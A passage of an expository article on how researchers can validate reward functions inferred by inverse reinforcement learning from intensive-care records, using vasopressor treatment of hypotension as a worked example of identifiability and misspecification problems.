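# Validating rewards inferred from clinical records without ground truth

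## What is inferred from the records, and what it would mean to validate it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer, from a record of someone's decisions, an objective that would explain them. In medicine the record is usually a hospital's electronic log of measurements and treatments. The objective is a reward function, which scores patient states and treatments. Some researchers want the reward to describe what clinicians are trying to achieve, and others want to use it in software that recommends treatments. Both groups need to know whether the inferred reward is correct, but for real patients nobody has the correct reward to compare it with.

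Doctors in intensive care usually define hypotension, or low blood pressure, as a mean arterial pressure (the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat) below 65 mmHg. They treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. Too little treatment can starve the organs of blood, and too much vasopressor can injure the heart and cut off blood to other tissue. A hospital's record might show a pressure of 58 at ten o'clock, a higher vasopressor dose at half past and a pressure of 67 at eleven, but it won't show why the doctor raised the dose, or why by that much and no more. The doctor's own explanation may also be incomplete. In *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management* (2020), Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez pointed out that an intensivist might explain the dose as a way to raise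 the pressure, and leave out the wish to keep the dose low enough to avoid harm from the drug.

### The parts of the model

IRL uses the terms of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that bring a high total reward over time. The standard model of this problem is the Markov decision process, whose parts are easiest to explain using the hypotension patient.

The state, $s_t$, describes the patient at time step $t$. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez extracted 18 repeated measurements for each patient, including blood pressure, heart rate, urine output and lactate (which tends to build up in the blood when tissue is short of oxygen), and assumed that the most recent values were enough to describe the patient. The action, $a_t$, is what the clinicians did in that step. With five dose levels for vasopressors and five for fluids, there were 25 possible actions every half-hour.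 In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) used only four actions per hour for their hypotension task: no treatment, a vasopressor, a fluid bolus or both. Such choices limit what any reward can capture. In the four-action version, doubling a vasopressor dose and leaving it unchanged count as the same action, so the inferred reward can hardly reflect a preference for low doses.

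The transition model, $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, gives the probability of each possible next state after an action. It assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything in the patient's history that affects what comes next. The policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the probability of each treatment in each state. For a patient at 58 mmHg who is passing little urine, it might be 70% vasopressor, 20% fluids and 10% wait. The reward, $r(s,a)$, scores state and treatment together. A plausible reward would add points for adequate pressure and urine output and subtract some for each step up in dose. The discount factor, $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives a reward $t$ steps ahead the weight $\gamma^t$. With hourly steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 24 hours from now counts about 0.79 times as much as the same reward now.

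Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put these together in the usual way. The decision-maker wants the policy with the highest expected discounted total:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

Reinforcement learning goes forward from a reward to a policy. IRL goes backward. Given the logged states and actions of many patients, it looks for a reward whose policy would have made those actions likely:

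$$\hat r = \arg\max_r \sum_{n,t} \log \pi_r(a_{nt} \mid s_{nt})$$

Here $n$ counts patients and $\pi_r$ is the policy that a candidate reward $r$ implies. There is a snag. Ordinarily the best policy for a given reward picks the same action every time it meets the same state, and no hospital record looks like that. Many IRL methods therefore assume a soft-optimal policy, which chooses better actions more often but not always:

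$$\pi_r(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of action $a$, meaning its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what is likely to follow. If one treatment's value is higher than another's by 1, the model makes it about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen; a gap of 3 makes it about 20 times as likely. Rawat and Rust explain that economists who study sequences of choices reached the same formula from a different assumption. They assumed that the decision-maker sees something the researcher does not, as clinicians on a hospital ward often do, so a perfectly consistent choice looks random to the researcher.

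Behavioural cloning, a simpler method, predicts the clinician's action directly from the patient's data without modelling a reward. The argument for inferring a reward is that it is more compact than a list of actions for each situation and that an expert can inspect it. A reward may also carry over better to new situations, since someone who knows the goal can work out what to do when the usual rule no longer fits.

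Many researchers write the reward themselves instead of inferring it. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes a sepsis study by Komorowski and colleagues that gave +100 if the patient survived 90 days and −100 if not. This reward ignores secondary aims such as a shorter stay or a lower cost. More detailed hand-written rewards have other problems. For example, a program that loses points for bad test results may learn to stop ordering tests.

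### Working offline

IRL methods generally start with a guess at the reward, compute the policy it implies, compare that policy's behaviour with the logged decisions, and adjust the reward to shrink the difference. They then repeat these steps with the adjusted reward. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each adjustment changes the weights. For example, if patients under the model's policy spend more hours on high-dose vasopressors than the real patients did, the update lowers the weight on high doses.

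The comparison step in the middle of the loop works differently in medicine than in robotics. Researchers can run a candidate policy on a robot and watch what happens. They can't do this with patients to tune a reward, so they must work offline, using only the logged data. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez therefore simulated patients from the records. To predict the next state after a given dose in a given state, their program found the most similar recorded patients who had received that dose and took the next state from among theirs. Simulation from records is reliable only near treatments that clinicians actually gave, so they gave the loop a warm start with a policy already trained to imitate the clinicians. They then used a second network to distinguish simulated treatment histories from real ones, and adjusted the reward based on its output.

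Benac and colleagues avoid simulation. They keep the values $Q$ roughly consistent with the reward along the transitions in the data by penalising departures. Neither method removes the basic weakness, which Riachi and colleagues stress. Each iteration of the loop needs an estimate of how good a treatment would be, even if clinicians rarely or never tried it in that kind of patient. Errors in these estimates can end up in the reward. For example, if the transition model underestimates how much fluids help, the loop will have to put extra reward on giving fluids to account for how often clinicians gave them, as if clinicians valued giving fluids for its own sake.

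Both hypotension studies draw on MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a series of public databases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez used MIMIC-III, with patients from 2001 to 2012, and ended up with 16,502 of them after excluding very short and very long stays. Benac and colleagues used its successor. The current release, which Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024), in *MIMIC-IV*, document, has 94,458 intensive-care stays by 65,366 people between 2008 and 2022. Each infusion comes with a start time, an end time, a rate and an amount, and the bedside chart supplies the vital signs. Any researcher who completes a training course and signs a data use agreement can get access, according to Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*. That makes it easy for different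 groups to test methods on the same patients. It also means that a good deal of what they find describes one hospital. (Other public databases exist, including one that spans 208 US hospitals.)

### Why there is no answer key

MIMIC records in detail what clinicians did but contains little about why. The free text in MIMIC-IV consists of radiology reports and discharge summaries, which doctors write when the stay is over. Problem list entries, mostly written by nurses at shift changes, mention the care plan, but none of these sources gives the aim of a particular dose.

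Even a written target apparently does not settle what clinicians are aiming for. MacKay, Piper and Docherty (2026), in *Targeting and monitoring mean arterial pressure in critical illness*, studied 66 patients in an Edinburgh intensive care unit, all of whom had a blood-pressure target in their notes. For 53 of them the target at admission was 65 mmHg, yet pressure averaged 81.5 overall and 77.6 among patients on vasopressors. Some of the gap has an ordinary explanation, since guidelines treat 65 as a minimum and some patients maintain a higher pressure without help. But the targets also did not match the consultants' stated priorities. Of the 18 consultants MacKay interviewed, 16 agreed that patients with chronic hypertension may need a higher pressure, but only 4 of the 24 such patients had a target above 65.

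*Vasopressor Use for Severe Hypotension* (Lamontagne, Cook and colleagues, 2017) found a similar gap in Canada. Among 56 patients in six centres, pressure on vasopressors averaged 75 mmHg, about 10 above what Canadian specialists had said they aimed for. The researchers suspected that nurses and doctors were taking great care to avoid under-dosing, but they had not collected the prescribed targets, so they could not tell whether anyone intended the higher pressure.

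An IRL method would face the same problem with less information. A reward that peaks at 75 mmHg could predict those doses well. So could a reward that doesn't increase above 65 but severely penalizes any dip below it, because a cautious clinician would then keep a margin. Or staff may have wanted 65 and been slow to turn the infusion down once the patient looked safe, in which case part of the pattern reflects workload rather than a preference about pressure. These three explanations would lead to different advice for the next patient.

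Clinicians cannot fully fill the gap by listing their aims. People leave out what seems obvious to them. For example, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez note that raising blood pressure for a while is useless if the patient then dies. The aims clinicians do list may not match their practice. Lamontagne and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of Canadian specialists said they aimed for higher blood pressure in patients with chronic hypertension, but Lamontagne's team found no such difference in its own measurements. An earlier review of documented targets for 369 patients found none either.

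Much of the doctors' reasoning also depends on information that never reaches the model. The Edinburgh consultants described adjusting to heart-valve disease, mental state and the response to a trial dose. One asked, "If cerebrating and peeing but MAP [mean arterial pressure] is low, so what?" Benac and colleagues use an invented example to show how such gaps affect an inferred reward. Doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else, but the dataset omits blood pressure. Standard IRL may then conclude that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes, although the data are equally consistent with every doctor having been right.

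It is also unclear whose aims the inferred reward represents. IRL typically models one decision-maker, but Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that the "clinician policy" in their data mixes the decisions of many people. Lamontagne and colleagues found that the blood pressure patients reached varied more clearly with the centre than with the patient's own characteristics, with a difference of about 12 mmHg between the highest and lowest centres after adjustment. Even within one hospital, it is hard to separate individual clinicians using the record. The caregiver code in MIMIC-IV identifies who documented an entry, and that person may not have given the treatment, let alone decided on it. If half a unit's doctors favour early vasopressors and the other half favour fluids, a single reward for the unit may not describe any of them.

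### Three claims that a validation can address

When researchers say that an inferred reward is valid, they may mean any of these:

1. The reward reproduces the decisions. Someone who pursued it would treat patients much as the logged clinicians did.
2. The reward matches what the clinicians were trying to achieve.
3. The reward is a good objective for care, one that a hospital should want its doctors or its software to pursue.

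A reward that reproduces doctors' decisions is enough for anyone who only wants to imitate them. It does not establish the doctors' aims, because many different rewards can imply the same policy. A reward that captures those aims exactly can also predict decisions badly if doctors acted on bedside facts that the state leaves out. Researchers test whether a reward reproduces decisions on data held out from fitting, usually by action matching, which is the share of held-out decisions that match the model's preferred action.

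Benac and colleagues call matching the aims the descriptive purpose of IRL, and it is the hardest claim to check, for the reasons above. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) usefully treats a reward as an imperfect observation of an underlying objective. Evidence of how imperfect it is can come from theory about what decisions could ever reveal, simulated patients treated according to a reward the researcher chose, tests of whether the result holds when assumptions and conditions change, and review by clinicians.

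A reward that captures what clinicians were aiming for may still be a poor objective for care, because clinicians can be sincerely and consistently wrong. *Septic shock in the era of precision medicine* (2026) reviews OPTPRESS, a trial in adults aged 65 or older. Of the patients whose doctors aimed for a mean arterial pressure of 80–85 mmHg, 39.3% died within 90 days, against 28.6% of those whose doctors aimed for 65–70. The investigators stopped the trial early, which can exaggerate a difference, but guidelines have also moved toward lower targets. *The Implementation Gap in Early Septic Shock Resuscitation* (2026) notes that the 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign suggests 60–65 mmHg for this age group. If the clinicians in a database had aimed for 80–85 in their older patients, an IRL method could recover that aim perfectly and return a reward that nobody should now use. Riachi and colleagues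 argue that treating records as demonstrations of optimal care undermines the goal of improving on current practice, though they still think IRL could offer a useful starting point for reward design. The most direct evidence on whether a reward is a good objective comes from comparing it with guidelines and patient outcomes, and from clinicians' judgement of whether its goals are worth pursuing.

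## What theory says decisions can reveal about a reward

Unlimited records of one unit's decisions, with nothing missing from the charts, would reveal the clinicians' policy and the transition model exactly. A reward is identifiable if that knowledge is enough to single it out. It usually isn't enough, because many different rewards lead to the same decisions, and a bigger database does not change that. Ng and Russell acknowledged this problem in the 2000 paper that introduced IRL. Researchers have since worked out exactly which rewards remain possible, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives one of the fullest accounts.

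### Changes to a reward that leave decisions alone

The simplest way to change a reward without changing which decisions are best is to add a constant. If every treatment in every state earns 5 extra points, every plan for a patient gains the same discounted total, $5/(1-\gamma)$, so the ranking of plans doesn't change. Zero therefore has no special meaning in an inferred reward, and a score of −3 for a high vasopressor dose doesn't show that clinicians thought the dose harmful. Because hospital stays end, this holds only if the extra points continue after discharge. If they stop at discharge, a longer stay earns more of them, which can change the ranking.

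Decisions also don't determine the scale of a reward. Someone who always picks the best action will pick the same one after every reward doubles. A soft-optimal decision-maker chooses more consistently when differences in value are larger, so scale does affect their choices. But the soft-optimal model also has a temperature, which sets how sensitive the decision-maker is to value, and doubling the rewards while halving that sensitivity gives the same policy. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) therefore follows the usual practice of fixing the temperature at 1 and measuring rewards on the resulting scale. Suppose one hospital unit gives a vasopressor to 90% of certain patients and another gives it to 75%. With the temperature fixed, the drug's long-run advantage comes out exactly twice as large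 in the first unit (2.2 against 1.1). Doctors there may value the drug more, or they may just be more consistent.

Reward shaping is harder to spot. Take any function $\Phi$ that gives each patient state a number, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward whenever a patient moves from state $s$ to state $s'$. With $\Phi = 10$ for normal blood pressure, $\Phi = 0$ for low pressure and $\gamma = 0.9$, clinicians gain 9 points when the pressure recovers, lose 10 when it falls and lose 1 for each step it stays normal. Over a long stay these terms cancel in pairs:

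$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

What remains of the shaping terms depends only on the patient's state on arrival, which no treatment can alter. The shaped reward still looks like a different goal because it rewards recoveries and penalizes stability. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a positive scale factor and a shaping term, which includes added constants as a special case.

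In the extreme case, an all-zero reward fits any set of records if we assume clinicians always choose a best action, because every action is then equally good. The soft-optimal model rules out this reward when the same treatments are available in every state. Under an all-zero reward, a soft-optimal clinician would choose each treatment with equal probability, and real clinicians don't.

Under the soft-optimal model, the decision-maker's less frequent choices also carry information about the reward. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. Software trained on that reward correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unavailable it goes to C, the outcome the user likes least. Records in which the user always chose A could not have exposed this mistake, but records in which the user sometimes chose B, and less often C,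 could have. Skalse and Abate proved more generally that an always-optimal policy almost never determines how the decision-maker ranks other policies, while a soft-optimal one always does, provided that the environment does not change.

That gain depends on assuming that the rarer choices reflect how strong clinicians' preferences are. If clinicians withhold the drug from 10% of patients with low pressure, the model uses that rate to estimate how strongly they prefer giving it, even if something missing from the dataset explains every decision to withhold it.

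### Every reward behind a soft-optimal policy

For a soft-optimal decision-maker, the full set of candidates has a simple formula. Write $V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$ for the value of being in state $s$, a smoothed version of the best available $Q$. The soft-optimal policy is then $\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\left(Q(s,a) - V(s)\right)$. Since $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, taking logarithms and rearranging gives

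$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(s') \mid s,a\right]$$

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that for any function $V$, the formula returns a reward that reproduces $\pi$ exactly and has $V$ as its true value function. They also proved that no other rewards fit $\pi$. The first result holds because substituting the formula into $\sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$ gives $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\exp V(s)$, which equals $\exp V(s)$ since the probabilities add up to 1.

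Counting gives the same result. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward contains $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $k-1$ independent numbers per state, because its probabilities must add up to 1, so one number per state remains undetermined. In a model with 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose, like the one Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez used, perfect records would fix 24 numbers in each state and leave one undetermined. That number is $V(s)$, how well off the clinicians consider a patient in that state to be. It matters to a researcher trying to understand their aims.

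Setting $V$ to zero everywhere gives $r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator because it always fits perfectly. It is behavioural cloning written as a reward, and it describes clinicians who care only about the present step. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods are tacitly built on the same assumption, because they make the probability of an action depend only on its immediate reward.

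Decisions reveal even less about rewards that change over time. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives the version of the formula for a stay of fixed length, which has one free value per state per time step. If clinicians' priorities may differ between the first hour and the tenth, the researcher can freely choose a value for each state at each hour.

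### Three rewards for the same vasopressor decisions

A small example shows how much the free values matter. A patient's blood pressure is low ($L$). On a vasopressor it returns to normal within one time step with probability 0.8, and without the drug with probability 0.3. Normal pressure ends the example and has value 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and clinicians give the drug 90% of the time. The formula becomes

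$$r(L,\text{drug}) = \log 0.9 + 0.82\,V(L), \qquad r(L,\text{no drug}) = \log 0.1 + 0.37\,V(L)$$

The coefficient 0.82 is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.2$, because the patient stays in $L$ with probability 0.2 on the drug, and 0.37 is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.7$. The rest depends on $V(L)$, which cannot be determined from the records. Here are three choices for it.

| Reward | $V(L)$ | Giving the drug | Withholding it | Drug use now | Drug use if the drug stopped working |
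|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-liking | 0 | −0.11 | −2.30 | 90% | 90% |
| Neutral | −4.88 | −4.11 | −4.11 | 90% | 50% |
| Drug-averse | −8 | −6.67 | −5.26 | 90% | 20% |

Under the drug-liking reward, clinicians like giving vasopressors, perhaps out of habit or because a protocol requires it, and don't mind low pressure in itself. Under the neutral reward, they are indifferent to the drug and use it only because it works. Under the drug-averse reward, each dose carries a penalty of about 1.4, which they accept because low pressure is much worse. The three rewards describe different attitudes, but all of them predict that clinicians give the drug 90% of the time.

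They give different choice probabilities once the drug stops working, so that pressure recovers with probability 0.3 whichever choice is made. The choice then has no effect on the patient's future, and only the immediate rewards matter. The difference between those rewards, $\log 9 + 0.45\,V(L)$, is 2.2, 0 and −1.4 in the three cases, which the soft-optimal formula converts to probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20%.

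The disagreement arises because a reward defined on a state and a treatment already averages over what might happen next. Suppose clinicians care only about recovery, worth 10 points. While the drug works, the average reward is 8 points with it and 3 without it. A reward that assigns 8 points to giving the drug and 3 to withholding it, whatever happens to the patient, leads to the same decisions. If the drug stops working, the recovery reward averages 3 points either way, but the fixed reward still assigns 8 to giving the drug. Skalse and Abate call this kind of change to the reward S′-redistribution, after the usual symbol for the next state. They proved that for a soft-optimal policy with a known temperature, shaping and redistribution together account for all the ambiguity.

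So no score computed from clinicians' actions under unchanged conditions can separate equivalent rewards. Action matching can't separate them because all three rewards favour the drug. All three also assign the same probability to the recorded decisions. Holding out patients or adding more of them makes no difference. Simulating patients doesn't help either if the simulator uses the old transition model. The same policy then produces the same treatment histories, so a network trained to tell simulated histories from real ones does equally well against each reward. Rewards fitted to the same real records can also disagree, and in that case nobody knows which one is right.

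Comparing the numbers in two rewards directly is also unreliable, because harmless differences can look large. Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance that first removes shaping and then uses a correlation, which ignores scale. Skalse and Abate also remove redistribution, for one chosen transition model. The three vasopressor rewards are at distance zero by their measure while the drug works, but differ once it stops working. When the true reward is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping the rewards that different methods infer and trusting the larger groups more. This is reasonable, but methods that all set the free values in the same way will agree for that reason alone.

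Skalse and Abate proved that after any change in the transition model, even in a single state, some previously equivalent rewards are as far apart as their distance measure allows. In the vasopressor example, if the drug's success rate falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the three rewards nearly agree, predicting that clinicians will use it 90%, 88% and 86% of the time. But $V(L) = -100$ fits the original records equally well and predicts about 1%. That reward implies that clinicians dislike each dose by about 43 units, which any doctor would immediately reject. The theorem covers the worst case over all rewards, including implausible ones that only knowledge from outside the records can rule out.

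### Separating aims from mistakes

The discussion so far has assumed a soft-optimal decision-maker. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption and asked what behaviour reveals about someone whose reward and competence are both unknown. They split the decision-maker into a reward and a planner, a function that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, habits and errors. Behaviour reveals only the policy that the reward and planner produce together.

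Without limits on the planner, decisions can't rule out any reward, because for any policy and any reward, some planner turns the reward into the policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always returns that policy. In the vasopressor example, the same decisions could come from clinicians who want normal blood pressure and are good at achieving it, or from clinicians who want their patients to stay hypotensive and consistently fail.

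The usual answer to a puzzle like this is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann tested that answer using a formal measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour can generate the policy, since running the planner on the reward is enough. So no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself. But three absurd explanations are hardly any longer than the policy:

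- a reward of zero and a planner that ignores its input
- a reward of 1 for whatever the person did and 0 for anything else, with a planner that maximises the immediate reward
- the negative of that reward, with a planner that minimises it

Each of these explanations takes only a few extra lines of code, so each is among the simplest available. The most troubling is the reversed one. If a sensible planner and reward fit the behaviour, putting a minus sign in front of both fits it too and adds almost nothing to the length, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite.

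They also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones because it must describe where people go wrong and by how much, but they present this as a conjecture. The result also depends on the programming language, because someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is a single character. They therefore limit the result to languages that can express operations such as negation briefly. The reversal argument requires only that limit, not the conjecture.

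This ambiguity is worse than shaping because more data from more settings may not help. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone inferring goals has to add normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people probably want or what counts as reasonable behaviour. These can't come from observing behaviour alone. People make such assumptions all the time when they judge one another's mistakes, and they often agree, which suggests that they share them.

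Nobody thinks intensive-care doctors want their patients to be hypotensive, but milder versions of the problem do come up. In the Canadian vasopressor study, for example, the choice of planner determines whether a researcher interprets the high pressures as a goal or as the result of delays in turning infusions down. With a soft-optimal planner, the researcher would infer a preference for higher pressure. To attribute the pressures to delays instead, the researcher would have to build delays into the planner, knowing from some other source that they happen.

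### Conditions that single out one reward

Under the soft-optimal model, extra information can determine the free values. Cao and colleagues proved that observing behavior under the same reward in two environments is often enough. If two decision-makers share a reward but face different transition models or have different discount factors, each policy gives its own expression for the reward, and setting the two equal yields linear equations for the values. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that identification is impossible if shaping the reward differently in the two environments can produce the same shaped reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022)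 also studies inference from several experts who share a reward.

In the vasopressor example, a researcher could watch the same clinicians after the drug stopped working. If they now used it half the time, the two immediate rewards must be equal, so $\log 9 + 0.45\,V(L) = 0$ and $V(L) = -4.88$. Only the neutral reward would remain. A smaller change in the drug's effectiveness is much less useful in practice. With a success rate of 0.7, clinicians would use the drug 90%, 88% or 86% of the time under the three rewards, and it takes about a thousand decisions just to get the standard error down to one percentage point. Cao and colleagues make the more general point that when the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies and transition models can make the inferred reward unreliable.

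Natural variation between hospitals is hard to use because the theorem requires the decision-makers to share a reward. Two hospitals may differ in their aims as well as in their staff, patients and equipment. A researcher who assumed that the Canadian centres shared a reward would attribute the whole difference in their patients' blood pressure to the environments. The difference between environments that the method needs may also be small, since a vasopressor probably works in much the same way from one hospital to another. Following one unit through a drug shortage or a change of equipment might be better, provided its aims stayed the same.

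Differences in how far ahead people look can also help distinguish between rewards. A clinician with a discount factor of zero, who cares only about the present step, would give the vasopressor 90%, 50% or 20% of the time under the three rewards, the same rates as if the drug had stopped working. But researchers rarely know anyone's discount factor. Rawat and Rust cite work that identifies it from choices under certain restrictions on the reward, and other work that uses experts with different planning horizons to identify the reward and the discount factor together.

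A known deadline can help for a similar reason. Choices near the deadline mostly reflect immediate rewards, because little future remains, while earlier choices also reflect later rewards. Cao and colleagues proved that this contrast identifies a reward that stays constant over time, if the final payoff is known and the actions lead to sufficiently varied outcomes. Intensive-care stays rarely have a deadline that clinicians know in advance. The end of a dataset that covers only the first 48 hours is not such a deadline, because clinicians went on treating patients afterwards.

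The other route is to restrict the form of the reward, for example by assuming that it depends only on the patient's state, so treatments earn nothing in themselves. Cao and colleagues give the exact conditions under which such a reward exists and when it is unique up to a constant. Since there are many more equations than unknowns, the data can sometimes show that no reward of this form fits. In the vasopressor example, the neutral reward is the one that fits. If the clinicians were in fact averse to the drug, the researcher would infer the wrong reward, and the good fit would not reveal the mistake. Intensivists do care about the harm of high doses, so a reward that ignores treatment can't be quite right for them.

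Adversarial IRL, a popular method, tries to avoid this by learning a shaping term alongside the reward, which is meant to capture whatever depends on the old conditions. In one test that Rawat and Rust describe, researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A policy trained by plain imitation failed completely, but the reward from adversarial IRL let the robot learn a new way to crawl. The proof behind the method applies only when each action has only one possible outcome and the reward doesn't depend on the action. But the same treatment can have different outcomes in patients, and the reward probably does depend on the action when the treatment is a vasopressor.

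Economists more often use an anchor action, whose reward they take as known in every state. This supplies the one missing number per state. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the idea by fixing the average reward under some reference policy instead. Some settings have a natural anchor. For example, a reader who stops buying episodes of a serial gets nothing more from it. In medicine the obvious anchor is giving no treatment, but setting its reward to zero is a strong claim about what clinicians want, because leaving a hypotensive patient untreated is not a neutral act. In the vasopressor example, it implies $V(L) = 6.2$ and a reward of 5.0 for giving the drug. Low pressure becomes better than normal pressure, which has value 0, and the model predicts that clinicians would go on using a useless drug 99% of the time. Rawat and Rust warn that the anchor is "far from innocuous" and that a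 wrong one still fits the policy perfectly.

Shehab and colleagues instead choose among candidate rewards by simplicity. One of their methods finds the reward that changes least often over time, and another looks for one built from the fewest features. These are sensible ways to pick a reward that people can read, but they don't show that the simpler candidate is the clinicians' own. For example, someone who walks from A to B may like B or dislike A, and neither explanation is simpler.

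### Predictions that need no single reward

For many purposes it doesn't matter which equivalent reward is correct. Van der Laan and colleagues proved that $\log \pi$, the trivial reward, gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transition model stays the same and clinicians are soft-optimal. In the vasopressor example, always giving the drug beats never giving it by 6.1 under all three rewards, because switching rewards changes both policies' values by the same amount. If the drug stops working, always giving it is better than never giving it by 5.9 under the drug-liking reward, no different under the neutral one, and worse by 3.8 under the drug-averse one.

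The formula also shows which what-if questions have a single answer. Equivalent rewards stay equivalent if the hospital withdraws one of several treatments or adds a known penalty to one of them. A penalty of 1 for each vasopressor dose lowers predicted use from 90% to 85% under all three rewards. A researcher can therefore predict the response to a new restriction or penalty without knowing the true reward, if the size of the penalty is known in the model's units. There is no single answer when patients' response to treatment changes, as with a more effective drug or a group of patients who recover more slowly than their charts would suggest.

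Rawat and Rust describe this as a middle position that econometricians have reached, in which some predictions are sensitive to the arbitrary choice of reward but important classes of predictions are not. A researcher can check whether a given prediction is sensitive by computing it under several equivalent rewards. This does not help determine whether clinicians like the drug, because equivalent rewards differ on that.

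### When the model of the decision-maker is wrong

All of these results assume that the researcher has the right model of how clinicians choose. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that the standard models are well known to be wrong in most applications. For example, people tend to discount the future unevenly and to treat risks differently from gains. So it matters how wrong a model can be before the inferred reward becomes inaccurate.

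Skalse and Abate worked out how much error each of the three standard models of behaviour tolerates. The model that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates none. If the goal is to rank all policies correctly, the soft-optimal model tolerates only a wrong temperature, which just rescales the reward. The closely related Boltzmann model values each action as if every later choice will be perfect. If the goal is only to find the best policy, it tolerates any behaviour in which the most frequent action in each state is the best one for the decision-maker's aims and every other action also happens sometimes. This condition could fail in hourly records of vasopressor infusions, where the most frequent action may be to leave the dose alone, more because the nurse is busy than because anyone has judged it best.

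Under all three models, assuming the wrong discount factor or transition model leads to the wrong reward. Suppose the neutral reward is the true one, and the researcher knows the correct reward for withholding the drug (−4.11). If the researcher assumes a discount factor of 0.8 when clinicians use 0.9, the inferred reward includes a false bonus of 0.55 for giving the drug. If the researcher has the right discount factor but believes the drug works 60% of the time, when it works 80% of the time, the false bonus is 0.88. In both cases, the bonus makes up for the researcher undervaluing the drug's benefit. If the drug stopped working, clinicians would use it 50% of the time, but predictions based on these two rewards would be 64% and 71%.

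These errors are moderate, but worse ones are possible. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. In the longer paper, they also show that none of the three standard models is robust to small changes in the observed policy. The logarithm in the formula illustrates how this can happen. If clinicians choose a treatment 1% of the time but the estimate is 0.1%, the treatment's inferred reward drops by 2.3. That is more than the gap between giving and withholding the drug under the drug-liking reward. Hospital data contain many treatments this rare.

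These theorems, like those on changed conditions, describe the worst case. A researcher with a restricted reward and a nearly correct model may do much better. Skalse and Abate cite an experiment by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. The obvious remedy is a better model of how clinicians choose, which researchers can build by adding known biases by hand or try to learn from data. Skalse and Abate report that one attempt to learn the model ran into serious practical difficulties. Learning the model and the reward together from the same behaviour also raises Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again.

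A good fit can't reveal that the model is wrong, either. Cao and colleagues proved that any policy that gives every action some probability is soft-optimal for some reward, whatever the discount factor and transition model. The researcher with the wrong discount factor and the one with the wrong success rate would therefore both reproduce the 90% exactly. Unless the researcher restricts the reward, showing that the model is wrong requires decisions made under different conditions or evidence other than decisions.

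## Predicting held-out clinical decisions

Most researchers who infer a reward from clinical records check it against other decisions in the same records. They set some patients aside, infer the reward from the rest, and count how often the resulting policy picks the treatment that clinicians gave. The check needs no other data, and it also works for methods that don't infer a reward, which makes comparison easy. Rewards that lead to the same policy get the same score, so even a perfect score would not establish what the clinicians were aiming for. In practice the scores are far from perfect, and they depend in large part on factors that have little to do with the reward.

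### From split to score

The researcher first splits the records by patient. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez trained on 80% of their hypotension patients and held out the other 20%. Splitting by time step would be a mistake, because a patient's chart at 10:30 looks almost the same as it did at 10:00, and a model trained on one could get the other right by memorization. Splitting by hospital stay reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, since some patients in MIMIC have several stays.

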